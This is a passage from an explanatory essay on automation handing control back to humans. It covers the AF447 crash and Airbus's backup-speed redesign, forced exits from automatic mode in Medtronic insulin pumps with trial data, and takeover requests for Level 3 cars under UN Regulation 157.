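If ice crystals block a probe, the total pressure it measures falls towards the static pressure, and the calculated speed drops although the aircraft has not slowed. In an example from the BEA, an A330 is flying at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8 (80% of the speed of sound) when its probe ices up. The displayed speed falls from 272 knots to 97. The displayed altitude falls by about 300 feet, because the computer uses the speed to correct the static pressure. The calculated wind changes from a 30-knot headwind to a 249-knot tailwind, because the computer compares the false airspeed with the correct ground speed.

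Each probe has a heater to prevent icing, but ice crystals can enter faster than the heater melts them and block the probe. The blockage usually clears by itself within a minute or two. The certification standard covered very cold water droplets, up to 30,000 feet and down to −40°C. Airbus had added stricter tests, some with ice crystals, but no wind tunnel could reproduce every condition an aircraft might meet.

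The A330's autopilot needed valid data from at least two of the three air-data computers and disconnected if it lost them. It ignored a speed that differed too much from the other two. Separate flight-control computers ran similar checks and also reacted if the speed they were using fell by more than 30 knots in one second. Like two-out-of-three voting in process plants, the scheme is vulnerable to a single cause that affects every sensor, such as a cloud of ice crystals that can block all the probes.

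### Four minutes over the Atlantic

The captain had left for his scheduled rest, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. The one in the right-hand seat was flying, and the one on the left was monitoring. The aircraft was in cloud at 35,000 feet, at night, in light turbulence.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:01:58 | The captain leaves the cockpit |
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, and automatic thrust follows within seconds |
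| 2:10:16 | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 2:10:36 | The left display shows a valid speed again, 223 knots |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously, at about 37,500 feet |
| about 2:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree again, at 185 knots |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

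Within ten seconds of taking over, the pilot flying had pulled the nose up to 11 degrees, and apart from a few insufficient corrections he kept the aircraft climbing. The speed on the left display was wrong for 29 seconds, and all three displays were right again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was close to its maximum height of about 38,000 feet and had lost some 90 knots.

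An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing, becomes so large that lift decreases. Normally the A330's flight-control computers prevent this even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. But the false airspeed readings that disconnected the autopilot had at the same moment switched those computers to "alternate law", a mode without that protection.

The stall warning made matters worse after the aircraft had stalled. To prevent false warnings, the system treated the angle of attack as invalid when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. In the stall, the measured speeds fell below that limit and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again.

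### Startle and lack of practice

A loud alarm signalled that the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilot flying took the controls at once. Nothing in the cockpit showed the reason. A check designed for events like the icing of several probes had caused the flight-control computers to change mode, but the screens listed only the consequences of the problem, one after another. One message gave a maximum speed and none gave a minimum, which the BEA thought could lead a crew to believe that flying too fast was the main danger. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning.

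The BEA considered the pilots' surprise normal for any crew. It attributed the first abrupt pull on the stick to startle and a lack of practical training in flying by hand at high altitude. It could not say for certain why the pilot kept pulling. The possible reasons it listed included that he was focused on keeping the wings level and that he wanted to climb out of the cloud, as he had said several times before the alarm.

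All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator within the previous year or so. In Air France's exercise, the three readings went wrong in a similar way, so no warning messages appeared, and the flight stayed below 10,000 feet. Air France pilots told the investigators that the exercise caused little or no surprise, since they knew what was coming. The airline also held its simulator stall training at low altitude and did not repeat it in recurrent training. According to the manufacturer's training manual, the aircraft's protections made practice in recovering from unusual attitudes unnecessary, but pilots would need that practice most in alternate law, which lacks those protections.

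Bainbridge warned that skills decay without use. The pilot flying had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, with 16 landings and 18 take-offs. On long flights the autopilot does nearly all the flying between take-off and landing, so he gained little experience of flying by hand in thin air during those hours. He may never have fully acquired the skill he needed at the handover, and if so, more flying of the same kind would not have helped.

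### How other crews fared

The BEA compared AF 447 with 13 other events in which Airbus A330s or A340s of five airlines lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected automatically in all of them, and every crew later got it back. The altitude generally varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, although five crews chose to descend, one by 3,500 feet. In one case the speed was continuously invalid for 3 minutes and 20 seconds, far longer than on the left display of AF 447.

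The investigators found no sign that any of these 13 crews had applied the procedure for unreliable speeds, and four crews had not identified the problem. The stall warning sounded in nine of the events. In a wider set of 17 similar events, many crews tended to consider the warning inconsistent with the situation. The pilots who came through safely mostly gave priority to keeping the aircraft on a steady path, or descended to gain more margin, until the speed readings returned.

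One crew came closer to losing control. On a flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003, both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, then pushed it down hard when the stall warning sounded. Over four minutes, the load on the aircraft swung between almost twice normal gravity and slightly less than zero. The altitude varied by less than 600 feet, so anyone judging by altitude alone would count this as a success.

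Airbus had told regulators of 17 cases of temporary probe blockage on its long-range aircraft between 2003 and 2008. If AF 447 is the 18th, one in 18 of these handovers ended in the loss of the aircraft. Eighteen events are far too few for a reliable rate, and unreported cases would lower it, but even one loss in several hundred would be a high rate for a fault that usually clears within two minutes.

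Airbus had classed a sudden loss of several airspeed readings as a "major" failure, two levels below "catastrophic", assuming that crews had trained for it. After each of 16 incidents reported between February 2005 and March 2009, Airbus concluded that the systems had worked as designed. This was correct in a sense, since the autopilot was designed to disconnect and leave the rest to the pilots, but it did not measure how well the pilots coped. In March 2009, two months before the accident, the European regulator concluded that it did not need to make airlines replace the probes.

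### Did the aircraft need its pilots?

Investigators simulated what the aircraft would have done if the pilot flying had not touched the stick after the autopilot disconnected. It would gradually have rolled further to the left, while its pitch (the angle of the nose) and altitude would have changed only slightly. Somebody or something therefore had to keep the wings level, but did not need to raise the nose.

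If safety was affected, the procedure for unreliable speeds required the crew to switch off the automatic systems, then set a pitch of about 5 degrees and a suitable thrust from memory. Once the flight was stable, they could look up more exact values in a table. None of these steps needs an airspeed reading, and the pitch and roll measurements came from inertial sensors, which ice in a Pitot probe doesn't affect. A computer can hold an attitude and look up values in a table at least as well as a startled pilot, and it could have started immediately.

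The data on board also contained evidence that the speeds were false. An aircraft can't lose 175 knots in a few seconds while its ground speed stays the same, unless the wind changes by an impossible amount. But the autopilot had no mode that used this evidence to keep flying, so it could only use speeds that might be wrong or disconnect.

Automation that uses wrong speeds is dangerous. In two of the 13 other events, the automatic thrust stayed on, and the engines' fan speed fluctuated between 48% and 100% of its reference value. In two more, crews re-engaged the autopilot when two speeds agreed but were both false. According to the BEA, an autopilot using false speeds could move the control surfaces in ways that don't suit the aircraft's real speed. Requiring two consistent sources was therefore reasonable, although it did not guarantee correct speeds.

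The handover on 1 June 2009 was necessary given the autopilot that Air France had, because disconnecting was probably better than continuing on false speeds. The same fault would have been non-critical if the autopilot had been able to hold the aircraft level on its remaining sensors. The pilots would still have had decisions to make, such as whether to turn away from the weather, but the autopilot could have kept flying and displayed a message that the speeds were unreliable. The mistake was in the design of the fallback, and the software could not correct it when the fault occurred.

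Most of the risk here came from h0, the term in the handover rule for the chance that the handover itself causes the loss. The airspeed readings were wrong, but the aircraft was flying normally. The rule treats h0 as small, which is probably right for a pilot taking over in clear daylight. But h0 can be much larger at night in cloud, with several alarms sounding and no reliable airspeed reading.

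### When the automation trusts a bad sensor

Two other accidents show what can happen when the automation keeps using a false reading. In February 1996, a Boeing 757 of the Turkish airline Birgenair took off from the Dominican Republic with a blocked Pitot probe, probably because of insects. The captain's speed display did not work during the take-off run, but the co-pilot's did, and the captain decided to continue. In the climb, the captain's display rose to a false 350 knots. According to the BEA's summary, this led the autopilot to raise the nose and the automatic throttle to reduce thrust, as if the aircraft were flying too fast. The aircraft was actually losing speed. Overspeed and stall warnings went off together, and by the time the crew disconnected the autopilot it was too late to recover.

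On 25 February 2009, about three months before the Air France accident, Turkish Airlines flight 1951 crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died. The aircraft, a Boeing 737-800, had two radio altimeters, which measure height by reflecting radio waves off the ground. Dutch investigators found that the left one had shown −8 feet while the aircraft was still nearly 2,000 feet up. The automatic throttle used that altimeter. Because the false reading was not flagged as faulty, the throttle went into its landing mode and reduced the engines to idle.

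The autopilot took its height from the right altimeter, which was working. It kept the aircraft on the descent path by raising the nose as the speed fell. For more than a minute, the two automatic systems used different height readings. The crew of three pilots had seen signs of the faulty altimeter but did not notice the loss of speed in time. The stall warning sounded at about 460 feet, too low for them to recover.

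This was a missed handover. Comparing the two altimeters would have revealed a difference of nearly 2,000 feet. The comparison could not have shown which altimeter was wrong, but it would have been enough to keep the throttle out of its landing mode or to alert the crew. The pilots' speed displays were correct, so they had the information they needed to intervene. But like the operators in Bainbridge's vigilance studies, they were watching a system that almost always works.

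Requiring two consistent sources would have prevented the automatic throttle on Turkish Airlines flight 1951 from acting on a single false height reading. The same kind of rule disconnected the autopilot on AF 447. Relaxing the rule would keep the autopilot on more often but risk more accidents like those of Birgenair and flight 1951. Tightening it would hand control to startled pilots more often. Reducing both risks requires better evidence about which reading is false.

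### A speed without a Pitot probe

Airbus has since added such evidence. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes a "digital backup speed", which a computer calculates mainly from the angle of attack, the load factor, the aircraft's weight and its configuration, such as the position of the flaps. The principle follows from an equation that the BEA gives for level flight, in which lift equals weight:

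m × g = K × Ps × Cl × M²

Here m is the aircraft's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, K a constant for the aircraft, Ps the static pressure and M the Mach number. Cl, the lift coefficient, depends on the angle of attack and the configuration. In a manoeuvre the wings must carry n times the weight, where n is the load factor. Solving for the Mach number gives:

M = √(n × m × g / (K × Ps × Cl))

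No term in this equation comes from a Pitot probe. A heavy aircraft that stays level at a small angle of attack must be flying fast, because otherwise its wings could not support it. If the lift coefficient is twice as high at the same weight and altitude, the speed must be about 30% lower.

The backup speed is accurate to within 15 knots either way, and the display strikes through its last digit as a reminder. In cruise, according to the BEA, one degree of angle of attack corresponds to about 25 knots, so an error of 0.6 degrees puts the speed off by about 15 knots. The stall warning speed in cruise is around 40 knots below the normal speed, so a 15-knot error leaves a reasonable margin against a stall.

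The angle-of-attack sensors can fail too. In November 2008, an XL Airways Germany A320 crashed after its crew improvised a test of the stall protections while those sensors were blocked. The backup speed is still useful because it usually fails for different reasons than the Pitot probes do.

With this extra source, the autopilot and automatic thrust can lose data step by step before they have to disconnect:

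| Air data still available | Earlier design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more consistent sources | Stay on | Stay on |
| One source | Disconnect | Stay on, while the backup speed checks the remaining source. No automatic landing |
| Backup speed only | Disconnect | Stay on, but follow only targets that the pilots select. No automatic landing |
| None | Disconnect | Stay on if flaps and slats are retracted, but only hold level flight and heading |

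In the last case, the automatic thrust keeps the aircraft in the middle of its flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes at which it can safely fly. This is a very simple form of degraded operation, and it does roughly what the procedure for unreliable speeds required of the Air France crew. On AF 447, such an autopilot would probably have kept the aircraft level for the minute or so until the speeds returned. This is an inference from the design, since Airbus reports neither a simulation of the accident nor a count of the disconnections the change has prevented.

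The redesign also helps pilots who do have to take over. They can press a button to display the backup speed, and turn that display off once the probes have cleared. A red "STALL" message supplements the spoken warning. In alternate law with the flaps retracted, the computers now limit how far a pilot can raise the nose, a protection the Air France crew did not have.

Faults unrelated to airspeed had also caused unnecessary handovers. Airbus writes that most reported losses of the automatic flight system come from a failure or reset of the flight management computer, which follows the planned route. On the older design, this also disconnected the autopilot, although the autopilot did not need the planned route to hold a heading and an altitude. It now stays on and follows the targets that the pilots select. On A320s, a double failure of the computers that report the landing gear's position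 also used to disconnect the autopilot, but a second source of that information now prevents this.

An autopilot that stays on through more faults gives pilots even less practice in taking over, so better sensors do not remove the problem Bainbridge described. Airbus considers self-study or aided instruction sufficient to familiarise crews with the changes. Such training may be enough to explain a new display, but it does not give pilots practice in flying by hand at 35,000 feet.

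### Which aircraft have it

The A350 was the first Airbus model whose autopilot could compensate for failed sensors and stay in control. In late 2018, Airbus was still developing similar upgrades for the A320, A330 and A380. Airbus says it has been upgrading the A320 and A330 since 2020, and that the backup speed has been available on all its aircraft types since 2021. On some aircraft the computers also select the correct reading for the pilots. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* describes a function that identifies a faulty probe and removes its reading from the display, and adds that the engines can also provide an airspeed measurement.

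Some aircraft may not have the change, even though it is available. Airbus supplies the software free of charge, but an airline has to take the aircraft out of service to install it, and some older aircraft have incompatible hardware. About 70% of A330s have a suitable computer for the related fix to the flight management fault. Airbus encourages airlines to upgrade the aircraft they can, even if this leaves them with a mixed fleet. An A330 flying in 2026 may still have an autopilot that disconnects when it can't find two airspeeds that agree, so its pilots need to know which version they are flying.

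## Insulin pumps that force their users out of automatic mode

When an insulin pump leaves automatic mode, the person who has to take over may be asleep or may be a seven-year-old child. An airliner, by contrast, normally has two pilots awake in the cockpit when its autopilot disconnects.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. With too little insulin, glucose rises, and a severe shortage can lead within hours to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls so low that the person may lose consciousness. A hybrid closed-loop system automates part of the dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose every few minutes, and a pump delivers the insulin through a thin tube. The steady supply between meals is called basal insulin, and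 a larger single dose is a bolus. The system is called hybrid because the user still has to enter the carbohydrates in each meal. The user has to do this because insulin under the skin acts too slowly for the algorithm to catch up once glucose has started to rise.

Boughton and Hovorka (2021), in *New closed-loop insulin systems*, identify Medtronic's MiniMed 670G as the first commercial closed-loop system. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in September 2016. Its algorithm is related to the PID controllers used in process plants, with an added correction for insulin already delivered. It adjusts the basal rate every five minutes, aiming for a glucose level of 120 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The usual goal is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL more than 70% of the time. Medtronic calls this automatic adjustment Auto Mode. In Manual Mode, the pump delivers preprogrammed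 basal rates, and the user has to make any corrections.

### When the 670G leaves automatic mode

*Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart in the Medtronic 670G* (Ozer, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) lists the limits for high glucose and for insulin delivery at which the pump leaves Auto Mode. The pump also leaves Auto Mode if it lacks sensor data or a calibration, which is a blood glucose value the user gets from a finger prick and enters to correct the sensor.

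| Trigger | Limit | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| High glucose | Above 300 mg/dL for 1 hour, or above 250 for 3 hours | Insulin is not reaching the body, for example because the tube is blocked |
| Delivery at the maximum | 4 hours, then 90 minutes of safe basal | The sensor reads too high and the pump gives an overdose |
| Delivery at the minimum | 2.5 hours, then 90 minutes of safe basal | The sensor reads too low and the pump withholds insulin |
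| No calibration or no sensor data | 90 minutes of safe basal | The pump doses on a wrong reading or on none |

Suppose a user needs 1 unit of insulin an hour, the pump can deliver at most 2 units an hour, and each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. If the sensor reads far too high and the pump runs at its maximum for four hours, it delivers 4 units too many. That is enough to lower glucose by 160 mg/dL, from a harmless 180 to a life-threatening 20. If the sensor reads too low and the pump delivers nothing for two and a half hours, glucose rises by about 100 mg/dL.

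A sensor that works correctly can produce the same pattern. After a large meal with too small a bolus, glucose really is high, and delivering the maximum is right. Like the controller of the fired heater, the algorithm can't distinguish the two cases, but a finger-prick test can. The pump lacks this second measurement, and it could prompt the user for one without giving up control of the insulin.

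### Ninety minutes of safe basal

In safe basal, a fallback mode with a time limit, the pump ignores the sensor and delivers insulin at a fixed rate calculated from the user's recent needs. This is tolerable for a short time because the error grows slowly. If the rate is wrong by 0.3 units an hour, the user in the example has 0.45 units too much or too little after 90 minutes, which changes glucose by about 18 mg/dL. That gives the user time to test a drop of blood and calibrate or replace the sensor, time that the pilots of AF 447 did not have.

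When the 90 minutes run out, the pump changes to Manual Mode, which also uses preset rates. What the pump does therefore changes little at that moment, but the user now has to notice and correct any error. A user who sleeps through the alarm gets the programmed rate until morning. If the sensor still works, the pump may be able to suspend insulin before glucose falls too low, but it no longer raises the dose when glucose is high.

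The high-glucose rule, as Ozer and colleagues state it, includes no period of safe basal, and leaving Auto Mode under this rule can make matters worse. When glucose is above 300 mg/dL, the algorithm has probably been delivering insulin faster than the programmed rate, so switching to Manual Mode reduces delivery unless the user gives a bolus. The alarm is useful because someone may need to replace a blocked tube, but the pump could sound the same alarm and stay in Auto Mode.

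Designers have chosen different time limits for this kind of fallback. *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, the protocol for a trial of a Cambridge system, describes a pump that returns to its programmed rate within 30 minutes of losing sensor data. The stated purpose is to limit both underdelivery and overdelivery. A shorter limit reduces the time the pump runs on an estimated rate but gives the user less time to restore the sensor.

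### What caused the exits

Ozer and colleagues compared a faster-acting insulin with a standard one in adults in Texas who already used the 670G. Each participant used each insulin for seven weeks, in random order. The researchers analysed data from 37 people and counted 1,194 exits from Auto Mode.

| Cause | Faster insulin | Standard insulin | Share of all exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High glucose | 142 | 217 | 30% |
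| Delivery at the maximum | 104 | 90 | 16% |
| Delivery at the minimum | 75 | 69 | 12% |
| User switched off Auto Mode or suspended the pump | 88 | 92 | 15% |
| Unidentified | 159 | 158 | 27% |

The algorithm's limits on insulin delivery caused 338 exits, or 28%. The share rises to 58% if it includes the high-glucose rule, another threshold the designers chose. The counts have no separate category for missing calibrations, which may account for many of the unidentified exits.

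Many of the high-glucose exits probably came from ordinary high glucose after meals, although the counts don't show how many exits were necessary. Participants had 29 blocked tubes during the trial, which would explain only 8% of the 359 high-glucose exits even if every blockage had led to one. The true share could be higher, because some blockages and leaks may have gone unrecorded. High-glucose exits were also about a third less frequent with the faster insulin, which brings glucose down sooner after meals, although the number of blockages was almost the same with both insulins (14 and 15).

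In such cases the user did have to act, because the 670G could not give a correction bolus by itself. As on AF 447, a human was needed because the automation had no fallback. The pump still did not have to leave Auto Mode, since a user can give a bolus while the algorithm keeps adjusting the basal rate.

People had to be willing to stay in Auto Mode at least 80% of the time to enter the trial. They were in it 69% of the time with the faster insulin and 68% with the standard one.

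### How often users had to take over

Exits were most frequent when people were new to the system. Petrovski, Al Khalaf and colleagues (2020), in *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, followed 30 children in Qatar who changed from injections to the 670G. The children and their parents had five two-hour training sessions, and the children used the pump in Manual Mode for three days before starting Auto Mode. Exits fell from 8.4 a week per child in the first two weeks of Auto Mode to 4.2 in the third month.

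Missed calibrations caused the most exits from automatic mode, though these fell from 3.3 a week to 1.3. Exits caused by high glucose fell from 2.8 to 1.2, and those caused by maximum insulin delivery fell from 1.1 to 0.5. Families also calibrated less often, 3.4 times a day instead of 4.3, so they probably learned to time their calibrations better. The clinic increased the insulin dose for a given amount of carbohydrate, which would have reduced high glucose after meals. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effects of practice from those of the new settings.

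The share of time the children's glucose spent in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL rose from 47% to 75%, and none of them had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. But their families were motivated and had close support, and after three months the pump was still leaving Auto Mode at a rate of more than 200 times a year.

### Users who gave up the automation

Vijayanand, Stevenson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, studied 71 children who started the 670G at a hospital in Perth. The 52 with sufficient data spent 78% of their time in automatic mode at four weeks, 69% at three months and 63% at six months. Ten of the 71 stopped using it altogether, six of them within six months. When the researchers asked families what they liked least, 12 of the 38 that answered named frequent exits from automatic mode, and ten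 named alarms that disrupted sleep. Five complained of too many false alerts, the problem that weakened people's responses in the alarm experiments.

Other studies found that more users stopped using automatic mode. Nefs (2022) reports in *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* that up to a third of users of a first-generation system stopped using the algorithm within three to six months. Boughton and Hovorka cite an observational study in which a third of 670G users stopped using Auto Mode within a year. They list calibrations, the number of alarms and the effort of avoiding forced exits among the reasons. Users also stopped because of supply problems, discomfort or disappointing results, so the exits explain only part of these figures.

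When users give up, they lose the benefit of the automation. In Perth, time in the target range rose from 59.8% before the children started to 67.6% at three months, a gain of nearly two hours a day, then fell to 65.6% at six months. The interruption cost c in the rule for handing over should therefore include the chance that an exit makes the user give up. Suppose each exit carries a 0.1% chance that the user gives up for the following year and loses those two hours a day. The expected loss per exit is then about 40 minutes in the target range, on top of the interruption. At 4.2 exits a week, even this small assumed chance would lead about 10% of users to stop within six months, close to the 6 of 71 who stopped in Perth.

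Some users stay in automatic mode but work around it. Nefs describes people who get more insulin by entering carbohydrates they have not eaten, and who hesitate to tell their doctors. Others eat less carbohydrate or exercise less to keep their glucose steady. People who rely on the algorithm may also forget how to count carbohydrates, the kind of skill loss Bainbridge warned of, and some worry about having to manage alone if the system breaks down.

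### What changed in the 780G

Medtronic's next system, the MiniMed 780G, received European approval in June 2020. In *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* (2022), Da Silva, Lepore and colleagues write that the conditions for leaving automatic mode had changed from those of the 670G to reduce the burden on users, but they don't list the new limits. They also write that the user can now choose a glucose target of 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL, and that the pump can now give correction boluses by itself.

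These boluses give the algorithm another option when it reaches its maximum basal rate. According to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, the pump can then give a correction every five minutes if glucose is above 120 mg/dL. A model predicts whether the dose would take glucose below 79 mg/dL within two hours, and the pump limits corrections to 8% of the day's insulin in any 45 minutes. The designers thus automated some of the user's work, with safety limits on the automatic response. A German and Austrian guideline from April 2026, *Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems, physical activity and sports*, still describes automatic corrections that start at the maximum basal rate and above 120 mg/dL.

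The sensor changed separately. The Guardian Sensor 3, which the 670G and the first 780G systems used, needs calibration every 12 hours, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*, a review of systems used in Europe in early 2023. The newer Guardian 4 needs none, which removes the most common cause of exits from automatic mode in Petrovski's study.

*Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Carlson, Sherr and colleagues, 2022) reports the main trial of the new algorithm, still with the Guardian 3 sensor. The 157 participants, aged 14 to 75, spent 95% of their time in automatic mode and had 1.2 exits a week. The most common causes were the user switching it off (0.3 a week), a missing calibration (0.3) and an expired sensor (0.2). High glucose and delivery limits, which caused most of the exits in the Texas trial, were not among the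 most common causes here. About a quarter of the exits happened at night.

Da Silva and colleagues analysed data from 4,120 users in nine countries. On average, users exited automatic mode 0.9 times a week. They started 0.5 of these exits themselves, and the system forced the other 0.4, or one every two and a half weeks.

Comparing these numbers across studies is risky, and the number of exits alone can be misleading. The last column of the table shows the time outside automatic mode divided by the number of exits.

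| Study | System | Exits a week | Time in automatic mode | Hours outside it per exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrovski and colleagues, first two weeks | 670G | 8.4 | 85% | about 3 |
| Petrovski and colleagues, third month | 670G | 4.2 | 90% | about 4 |
| Ozer and colleagues | 670G | 2.3 to 3.2 | 68 to 69% | about 16 to 23 |
| Carlson and colleagues | 780G algorithm | 1.2 | 95% | about 7 |
| Da Silva and colleagues | 780G | 0.9 | 94% | about 11 |

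The rate for Ozer and colleagues is a range because their counts may cover all 14 weeks or only the ten they used for their other analyses. The adults in Texas had fewer exits than the children in Qatar but spent far more time in Manual Mode. The adults may have taken longer to return, or chosen to stay out. The hours per exit are rough because they include any time the user was not wearing a sensor, but they suggest that designers should make it easy to return to automatic mode as well as reduce exits.

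Medtronic employed most of the people who wrote the 4,120-user analysis and several of those who wrote up the main trial. The trial had no control group, and more than half of its participants were already using a hybrid closed-loop system. The 4,120 users had all uploaded at least ten days of data after starting automatic mode, and the researchers did not know how many others had given up. They followed users for an average of 54 days, whereas in Perth the use of automatic mode kept falling for months.

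Data on the newer sensor cover a longer period. *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop* (Cordero, Dai and colleagues, 2023) analysed an average of 144 days of data from each of 36,303 people using the 780G with the Guardian 4. These users spent more than 90% of the time in automatic mode and tested their blood about once a day, while users of the older sensor tested more than three times a day. Exits averaged 0.1 a day, but that figure is rounded and could mean anything from about 0.35 to 1.05 a week, so it doesn't show whether the calibration-free sensor reduced exits below 0.9 a week.

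### The same people on both systems

The best evidence that the new algorithm made the difference comes from FLAIR, a randomized crossover trial reported in *A Comparison of Two Hybrid Closed-Loop Systems in Adolescents and Young Adults* (Bergenstal, Nimri and colleagues, 2021). Its 113 participants, aged 14 to 29, used the 670G for about three months and the new algorithm for another three, in random order, so the choice of participants doesn't explain the difference. The sensor doesn't explain it either, because both systems used the Guardian 3, according to a summary of the trial's design by Veeva, a clinical trials software company. The medical news service MDedge reports that a US government institute funded the trial.

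Boughton and Hovorka report that participants spent 86% of the time in automatic mode with the new algorithm and 75% with the 670G. The new algorithm also had fewer alerts and fewer exits from automatic mode. Time in the target range was 67% with the new algorithm and 63% with the 670G. Time below 70 mg/dL was 2.1% with both, so the extra time in automatic mode did not increase low glucose.

FLAIR doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new exit rules, because the automatic corrections and the lower glucose target were introduced at the same time. Automatic corrections would reduce high-glucose exits even under the old rules. Measuring the effect of the rules alone would require changing only the limits, not the dosing.

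There is less evidence on serious harm. Kadiyala, Hovorka and Boughton (2024), in *Closed-loop systems*, record one episode of severe hypoglycaemia with the new algorithm in FLAIR, none with the 670G, and no ketoacidosis with either. One event is too few to show a difference. Each system had about 26 person-years of use, and even with no events in that time, the true rate could be as high as one per nine person-years. The main trial of the new algorithm adds about 39 person-years without severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. These results are reassuring about common harms, but both trials could easily have missed a hazard that affects one user in a hundred each year.

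Other manufacturers' systems also keep their users in automatic mode most of the time. Kadiyala and colleagues found real-world figures of 63 to 90% for the 670G and 90 to 99% for later systems, including those of several other companies. They point out that no randomized trial has directly compared the companies' systems.

### Exits that still need a person

An algorithm can't adjust the dose to a reading it doesn't have, so somebody has to replace an expired sensor. A Guardian 4 lasts seven days, so the pump can announce the replacement well ahead. If the user misses it, the pump can reasonably deliver safe basal for a period and then hand over. The older sensor also needs the user to calibrate it, but better hardware has removed that need.

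If glucose stays high because insulin is not reaching the body, the user has to intervene. More automatic boluses won't help if the tube has come out, so the system needs to sound an alarm and hand over to the user. Low glucose can also require the user to act, because the pump can stop the insulin but can't supply sugar. In both cases, the algorithm can stay on while the user fixes the tube or eats something.

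Users started more than half of the exits from automatic mode in the 4,120-user analysis. The data don't record why, but users may have distrusted the algorithm or made a sensible decision based on information the algorithm lacked, such as planned exercise.

The most frequent remaining request is to enter each meal. In a later trial that Cordero and colleagues describe, Petrovski's team assigned 34 adolescents on the 780G to enter either exact carbohydrate amounts or a simplified meal size. The exact group spent 80.3% of the time in the target range and the simplified group 73.5%, a difference of more than an hour and a half a day. Developers are now testing systems that need no meal entries. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* (2025) draws on a trial of one such system, CamAPS HX, in 24 adolescents whose glucose had been above target. Two optional buttons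 let them request stronger or weaker dosing, but the researchers told them not to use these routinely.

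## Level 3 cars that ask the driver to take back the wheel

Under the main international rule for automated motorway driving, a driver normally gets at least 10 seconds to take back the wheel before the car starts to stop by itself. At 60 km/h, the car covers about 167 metres in that time. By comparison, an insulin pump that loses its sensor can deliver insulin at a fixed rate for 90 minutes while its user wakes up and replaces the sensor.

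The engineering society SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the car does all the driving within its operational design domain, for example on a motorway in dry weather below a certain speed. This is the only level at which the driver may stop paying attention, perhaps to read or watch a film, but must still respond to a takeover request. A Level 4 car can always bring itself to a safe state within its domain, so it doesn't need a driver ready to take over.

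The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed for long periods. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic, in practice motorways. The original version took effect in January 2021 and limited the speed to 60 km/h. Since January 2023, an amended version has allowed up to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four later supplements, the last adopted in June 2025. They cover matters such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes, and do not change the rules for takeover requests.

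### What makes the car ask for a driver

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and distinguishes planned from unplanned events. A planned event is known in advance, such as the exit where the car has to leave the motorway. An unplanned event isn't known in advance but is very likely to happen at some point. The regulation's examples include road works, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry.

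| Trigger | What the regulation fixes | What the maker decides |
|---|---|---|
| Planned event | The request comes early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds | Where the domain ends |
| Unplanned event | The request comes as soon as the car detects the event | Which events the car can handle alone |
| System failure | The request comes immediately if the car can no longer meet the regulation | How many backup sensors and computers the car has |
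| Driver out of the seat for more than a second, or unbuckled | The request follows | Little |
| Driver apparently unavailable | A warning comes at once, and a request after 15 seconds at most | Which signs of availability the car monitors |
| Driver brakes, accelerates or indicates | The request follows if the input exceeds a threshold | The threshold |

Many handovers depend on the conditions in which the maker chooses to let the system drive. The regulation mentions bad weather but sets no limit on rainfall, and it does not confine these systems to daylight. Mercedes-Benz at first restricted its Drive Pilot to daytime, while BMW's Personal Pilot L3 could also drive in the dark. At dusk, the Mercedes would hand over and the BMW would drive on, although both met the same regulation. Similarly, a car that can follow temporary lane markings at road works does not need to hand over because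 of them.

The maximum speed a maker chooses depends on the sensors. A car approved for 60 km/h must detect objects at least 46 metres ahead, and the minimum rises to 90 metres for 100 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the car must also be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, so that it can reach a hard shoulder if there is one. A maker that avoids these costs gets a car that can drive itself in a traffic jam but has to return the wheel when the jam clears. Nothing has failed, and the car could continue at 60 km/h, but that would be dangerous among vehicles travelling at 120 km/h, so the maker's decision years earlier means the driver has to take over.

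Each car must carry a recorder that logs whether the car or the driver was in control and when, which matters to courts and insurers. A working recorder is a condition for using the system, so if it fails, the regulation requires an immediate request for the driver to take over. The car still drives as well as before, so the handover is unnecessary for road safety. A milder response would be to finish the current journey under automation and not start another.

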